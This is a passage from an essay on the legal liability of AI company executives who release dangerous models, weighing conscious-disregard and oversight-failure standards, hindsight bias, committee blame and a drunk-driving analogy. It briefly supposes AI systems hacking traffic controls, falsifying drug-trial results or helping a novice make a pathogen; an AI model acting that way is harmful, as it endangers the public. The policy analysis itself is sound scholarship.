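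In press accounts, both men objected to their companies' general approach, and neither accused a leader of ignoring a particular test result. Two departures are also too few to show how most employees regard the internal channels. But Hubinger's reply suggests that Coxon's concern had already reached senior people at Anthropic, so a better reporting system might not have kept him from leaving. He objected to what the company did with information it already had. An oversight-failure standard would do little to address that objection, and a conscious-disregard standard would help only if a leader knew that a particular release was dangerous.

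The whistleblower laws would not have helped them much either. An employee who resigns by choice usually has no retaliation claim, and SB 53 does not list social media or magazines among the protected channels for raising a concern. Yet sources told Semafor that Coxon's public resignation was a large part of the motivation for the AI safety bill that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Other employees may conclude that a public resignation achieves more than a memo. If the most worried people leave, the company will have fewer staff willing to write the next warning, and its leaders will find it easier to say that nobody warned them.

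## Whether each standard blames the right people

A rule that makes leaders more careful can still be unjust if it punishes people who did nothing wrong. The culpability principle in criminal law guards against this by allowing the state to punish a person only for her own blameworthy choice. Sepinwall's *Crossing the Fault Line in Corporate Criminal Law* (2015) argues for relaxing the principle for company leaders, but quotes William Blackstone's classic eighteenth-century statement of it, that a crime requires "a vicious will" and an unlawful act that results from that will. If the state follows this principle, people can stay out of prison by choosing well. The state also should not convict people who did nothing wrong because a conviction publicly declares that they did.

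A conscious-disregard standard satisfies the principle almost by definition, because it applies only to a leader who saw the danger and went ahead. It can still single out the wrong person. Suppose two chief executives release equally dangerous models. One reads every evaluation and takes a risk she thinks is worth taking. The other finds safety dull and never opens a report. Only the first can be reckless under this standard, though many people would think worse of the second. The law professor Kenneth Simons calls this callousness "culpable indifference" and argues that it can make a person more blameworthy than someone who only just qualifies as reckless.

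An oversight-failure standard can apply to an executive who never reads warnings, but it also covers people who made no real choice. Some theorists, including Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, think negligence never deserves punishment, because someone who fails to notice a risk has not chosen to run it. One reply is that the choice may have come earlier. The chief executive in variant C, who told staff not to send her bad results, chose to be uninformed. In variant D, whether she made such a choice depends on why there was no channel for warnings. If she rejected a proposed channel because it would slow down releases, she made a choice that a court could blame her for, but if a reorganisation removed the channel by accident, she may have been merely inattentive.

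The principle matters less in a derivative suit, which cannot send a leader to prison. Most of the argument is therefore about criminal law.

### Three bad managers

In *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, Buell (2017) accepts that leaders can bear serious moral responsibility for a disaster, but argues that criminal law cannot punish most of them without abandoning its principles. He imagines three chief executives.

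Albert runs a chemical company and often plays golf and drinks scotch instead of going to work. One day worn-out equipment explodes and kills the employees in the plant. Brad runs a bank that pays its traders large bonuses for profits. Five of them hide losses that reach $1 billion, and the bank collapses. Clara orders her engineers to design a car that costs no more than $15,000 and weighs no more than 1,500 pounds, and takes no interest in the details. They meet both limits with a cheap fuel tank that explodes easily in rear-end collisions, and 500 people die.

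Albert did nothing, and criminal law rarely punishes omissions. Brad designed a bonus scheme, but that is not fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. Clara comes closest to criminal fault, since her order made a cheaply built car inevitable. But all cars kill some people, and Buell doubts that anyone could say how low a price would make her order a crime.

The chief executive of an AI company could easily be in Clara's position. If she sets a launch date and a performance target and discourages bad news, she can make it likely that staff will skip a safeguard, and she may never know that they did. Buell gives two reasons for not convicting her. First, large companies depend on delegation, so her real duty is to delegate properly, and if she has done so, convicting her punishes her for somebody else's mistake. Second, useful industries involve risk. If knowing that her industry is dangerous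 were enough to make a leader reckless, she would be reckless whenever she spent less than all the company's money on preventing violations.

This argument is little help to the chief executive in variant A, who read the memo and overrode it. Buell writes that Clara would be "quite likely" reckless if someone had told her that only a possibly unsafe tank would meet her limits and she had said to build the car anyway. He thinks the cases against the top managers of BP and General Motors lacked this kind of evidence. An AI company that tests its models produces such evidence routinely, so it should be missing less often in cases against AI company leaders, provided the test results reach them.

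### Blame that comes with the job

Sepinwall would hold some leaders guilty even if they neither took part in their company's crime nor carelessly failed to prevent it. She starts with how leaders get credit for a company's success. According to a popular story, a janitor at Frito-Lay invented Flamin' Hot Cheetos, one of the company's most successful snacks. People still credit the company's president for them, though he did not invent them. Companies also pay executives bonuses for meeting a profit target without working out how much each executive contributed.

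Sepinwall thinks this makes sense because a company expects its executives to commit themselves to it and share its fortunes. She argues that the same commitment makes it fair to blame them when the company commits a crime. She bases both the praise and the blame on commitment, not on the idea that anyone who takes the benefits of a job must accept its burdens.

One objection is that the opposite of an unearned bonus is a lost bonus, and a criminal record is much worse. Sepinwall partly accepts this. She would begin with a conviction and no further penalty, then add sanctions, mostly short of prison, for leaders from whom the company expects more commitment. But a conviction alone can end a career. It also carries a stigma because the public assumes the convicted person did something wrong, and that assumption would weaken if courts regularly convicted people who had not.

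Her strongest point against Buell is that his view favours the leaders of large companies. As a company grows, its chief executive delegates more and knows less, so the people with the most power and pay become the hardest to convict. He admits this, and would respond by prosecuting the company, which also embarrasses its managers, and by regulating it better beforehand. He suggests, among other things, making senior managers document that they have reviewed the facts and approved the decision. At an AI company, a chief executive who had to sign for the evaluation results before each release could not remain as ignorant as Clara. If she signed without reading them, a court could fairly blame her for that choice.

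His strongest objection to Sepinwall is the case of a leader who delegates well. Suppose a chief executive hires an excellent head of safety, pays for every test and reads the results, but a few senior employees secretly falsify them and the company commits a crime. Sepinwall would still consider her blameworthy, though less so than the employees who falsified the results. Few jurors would agree, and it is hard to see what more anyone could reasonably have asked of her.

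Other critics doubt that convicting such leaders would deter corporate crime. Hasnas (2019), in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, argues that extending this kind of liability would probably increase it. In later work described in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Duke Law Professor Samuel Buell on the Limits of Individual Prosecutions*, Buell uses the records of more than 100 prosecutions to argue that charging individuals does little to deter the most significant corporate crimes. Sepinwall agrees that deterrence alone could not justify punishing the innocent, so she does not rest her case on it. But if the critics are right, a legislature would have less reason to adopt her view.

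### Judging a release after the disaster

Jurors can blame the wrong people even under a fair standard if they apply it badly. They usually hear a case because something terrible has happened, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents were careless.

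In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested hindsight bias on 76 Stanford students. Each student watched slides and heard a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. Ice or a loose boat could get stuck under the bridge and flood the land upstream. An operator who could raise the bridge in winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause about $1 million in damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. The researchers told all the students this threshold.

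Some students acted as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups received nearly the same evidence from witnesses. The judge also warned some of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

| Group | Students | Share who thought the operator was necessary |
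|---|---|---|
| Planning committee, before any flood | 25 | 24% |
| Jurors, after the flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| Jurors, after the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

Most people who judged beforehand made the same choice as the city, but most who judged afterwards called it negligent. The warning made almost no difference. The experiment was small, the students did not deliberate like a real jury, and nobody told the jurors that the bakery had to prove its case. A trial may also lead people to think about blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. But other researchers have found hindsight bias in doctors, nurses and voters, so the bias is probably not limited to students.

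A negligence version of the oversight-failure standard is more exposed to hindsight bias than a conscious-disregard standard, because it requires the jury to decide what a careful leader would have foreseen. After an attack, a reporting system that missed one warning looks inadequate. A conscious-disregard standard gives some protection because the prosecutor must also prove what the leader actually thought, and documents from the time can contradict a juror's feeling that she must have known. If the documents are ambiguous, though, that feeling may decide the case. Jurors must also judge whether the risk was substantial, which is much like estimating the chance of a flood. A strict rule like the one some judges find in *Park* leaves less room for hindsight because nobody has to estimate what the officer could have foreseen, but it convicts people who may have been careful.

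The experiment suggests that thresholds a company writes down in advance often will not solve the problem. The students had a threshold, but the bias affected the probability estimate they compared with it. The same could happen with OpenAI's "meaningful" help threshold, since a jury that knew a novice had made a pathogen with the model would find it hard to believe that the help had ever looked trivial.

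A threshold works better if applying it requires no estimates. Suppose a company's rule is that a model scoring above 60 on a named test may not go on sale until a particular safeguard is running. The score and the date the safeguard started running are in the records, and a later attack cannot change either. Hindsight could still influence a jury deciding whether 60 was a sensible limit or the test was good enough. The most useful evidence on those questions would be any reasons the company wrote down when it chose the limit.

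### When everyone relied on someone else

A release decision at a large AI company may involve a safety committee, the chief executive and the board. After a disaster, the chief executive says the committee approved the release. Its members say they only advised, and expected the board to look closely at difficult cases. The directors say management told them the process had gone well. Buell describes a joke at General Motors about the "GM salute", in which an employee crosses her arms and points to the people on either side of her.

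If all of them honestly trusted the others, a court applying a conscious-disregard standard might find nobody at fault, even though the company as a whole had every fact it needed. Under an oversight-failure standard, the court could find all of them at fault, including a director who had good reason to trust a capable committee. To assign blame fairly, the court has to ask what each person had reason to doubt. Relying on someone is reasonable if that person is really doing the checking, so a chief executive cannot reasonably rely on the committee if she knows it treats her as the final safeguard.

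Voting creates a different difficulty. Suppose all five members of a committee have read the same alarming report and vote four to one for release. Each of the four can truthfully say that the result would have been the same without her vote. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose work Sepinwall discusses, would not accept that excuse, because he holds people accountable for what a group does if they deliberately took part in it. Sepinwall objects that this fails in large organisations, where members disagree about their goals, but finds it convincing for small groups with a narrow purpose. A committee deciding whether to release one model is such a group. If its members knew different things, someone who saw only a reassuring summary is less to blame than a colleague who read the full report.

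### The person who signed the warning

The head of safety in the hypothetical case has the clearest paper trail of anyone in the company. Her memo proves that she understood the danger, while the chief executive may have overridden her warning in a conversation that nobody recorded. An investigator who starts with the documents will therefore identify her first, even though she raised the alarm.

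Prosecutors have charged junior people first in the past. After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, they charged two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with manslaughter. Judges dismissed some of those charges, ruling that the statute did not cover the men's jobs. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution offence, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge. Buell writes that jurors in several prominent cases have called such defendants scapegoats. He thinks the jurors meant that senior managers, who had created the culture and incentives, were more responsible than the defendants.

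Under a conscious-disregard standard, the head of safety's request for a delay should protect her, because she knew of the risk but did not disregard it. Her position is weaker if she still helped with the release after her request was refused. If she signed the public safety report or approved the final safeguards, a prosecutor could argue that she went ahead despite what she knew. Under an oversight-failure standard, her job title could make her liable. A company or legislature could name her as the person responsible for safety without giving her the power to stop a release, and she would then be held responsible for someone else's decision.

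Sepinwall's theory might excuse the head of safety. A member of a group who "sincerely and valiantly" protested before it did wrong may escape blame, depending on how serious the wrong was, how hard the member protested and how committed they otherwise remained to the group. It is unclear how much protest is enough, and one memo might not be if the head of safety could also have gone to the board or a regulator. Yet it seems harsh to demand that she risk her career while the person who overruled her risks nothing. In an earlier article, Sepinwall proposed that prosecutors charge only executives whom people would credit when the company does well. That test favours the head of safety, since the public usually credits the chief executive for a successful launch.

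Some junior employees deserve blame. At General Motors, the engineer responsible for the faulty ignition switch corrected its design but did not document the change, which kept investigators from finding the cause of the deaths. A tester who hid a bad result would be similarly at fault. A court needs a record of who overrode whom so that it can distinguish these employees from those who warned of a danger. A company could provide one by requiring anyone who rejects a safety recommendation to sign the rejection and give reasons.

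### Driving drunk

Dean Baker (2026) argues in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* that AI executives should face prison if they press ahead without necessary safeguards. Baker, an economist, is less worried about human extinction than about more ordinary disasters, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls, falsifies the results of a drug trial or destroys a bank's records. Society jails drunk drivers because they greatly increase the chance of an accident, and he wants the same standard for AI companies.

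He also writes that executives should be punished very severely "if they mess up", which seems to mean punishment after harm has occurred. His drunk-driving analogy supports a stricter standard, because the police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone.

There is a good argument for the stricter version. Suppose the chief executives of two AI companies override identical safety memos, and an attacker happens to use only one company's model. The executives made the same choice and differ only in what philosophers call moral luck. If the law punishes choices, it should punish both. Criminal law usually compromises by punishing a failed attempt less severely than the completed crime.

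A small chance of disaster does not by itself rule out liability. American adults reported driving after drinking too much about 147 million times in 2018, and crashes involving drunk drivers killed roughly 10,500 people that year. That is about one death for every 14,000 trips, yet legislatures treat each trip as a crime. A release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people is far more dangerous than one such trip.

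But researchers know the risk of drunk driving from millions of trips, while the one-in-a-thousand figure for a model would be an estimate, and other experts might honestly put it at one in a million. The public also loses almost nothing when drunk driving is forbidden, because the driver could nearly always take a taxi. Buell writes that corporate crime, by contrast, is "not Russian roulette, or drag racing, or drunk driving", because it arises from activities that people value, such as making medicines. Releasing a useful AI model is also an activity that people value.

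The lack of an agreed limit is a bigger problem for the analogy. Most American states set a blood alcohol limit of 0.08% for drivers, and police can test for it at the roadside. A driver can know in advance what is forbidden, and a jury does not have to decide how dangerous the trip was. AI companies' own thresholds seldom offer that certainty. In *On the Money* (2026), an edited version of his argument, Baker says that the companies know their product is dangerous, but that kind of general knowledge does not amount to recklessness.

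Baker presents criminal liability as simpler than regulation, partly because he distrusts regulators. Yet drunk-driving law is simple because legislators have already set a blood-alcohol limit. Without an equivalent limit for AI, prosecutors would have to argue the risk of each release from scratch, and they might struggle to persuade jurors if nobody had been hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate a danger that has not yet materialised. In their study, about three-quarters of the planning committee thought the bridge operator unnecessary.

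Drunk-driving law also penalises drivers who avoid finding out whether they are over the limit. Most states suspend the licence of a driver who refuses a breath test, without having to prove that he was drunk. A similar rule for AI could bar an executive from approving releases if she had skipped a required evaluation. It would penalise a choice she had clearly made, and nobody would need to decide how dangerous the model was.
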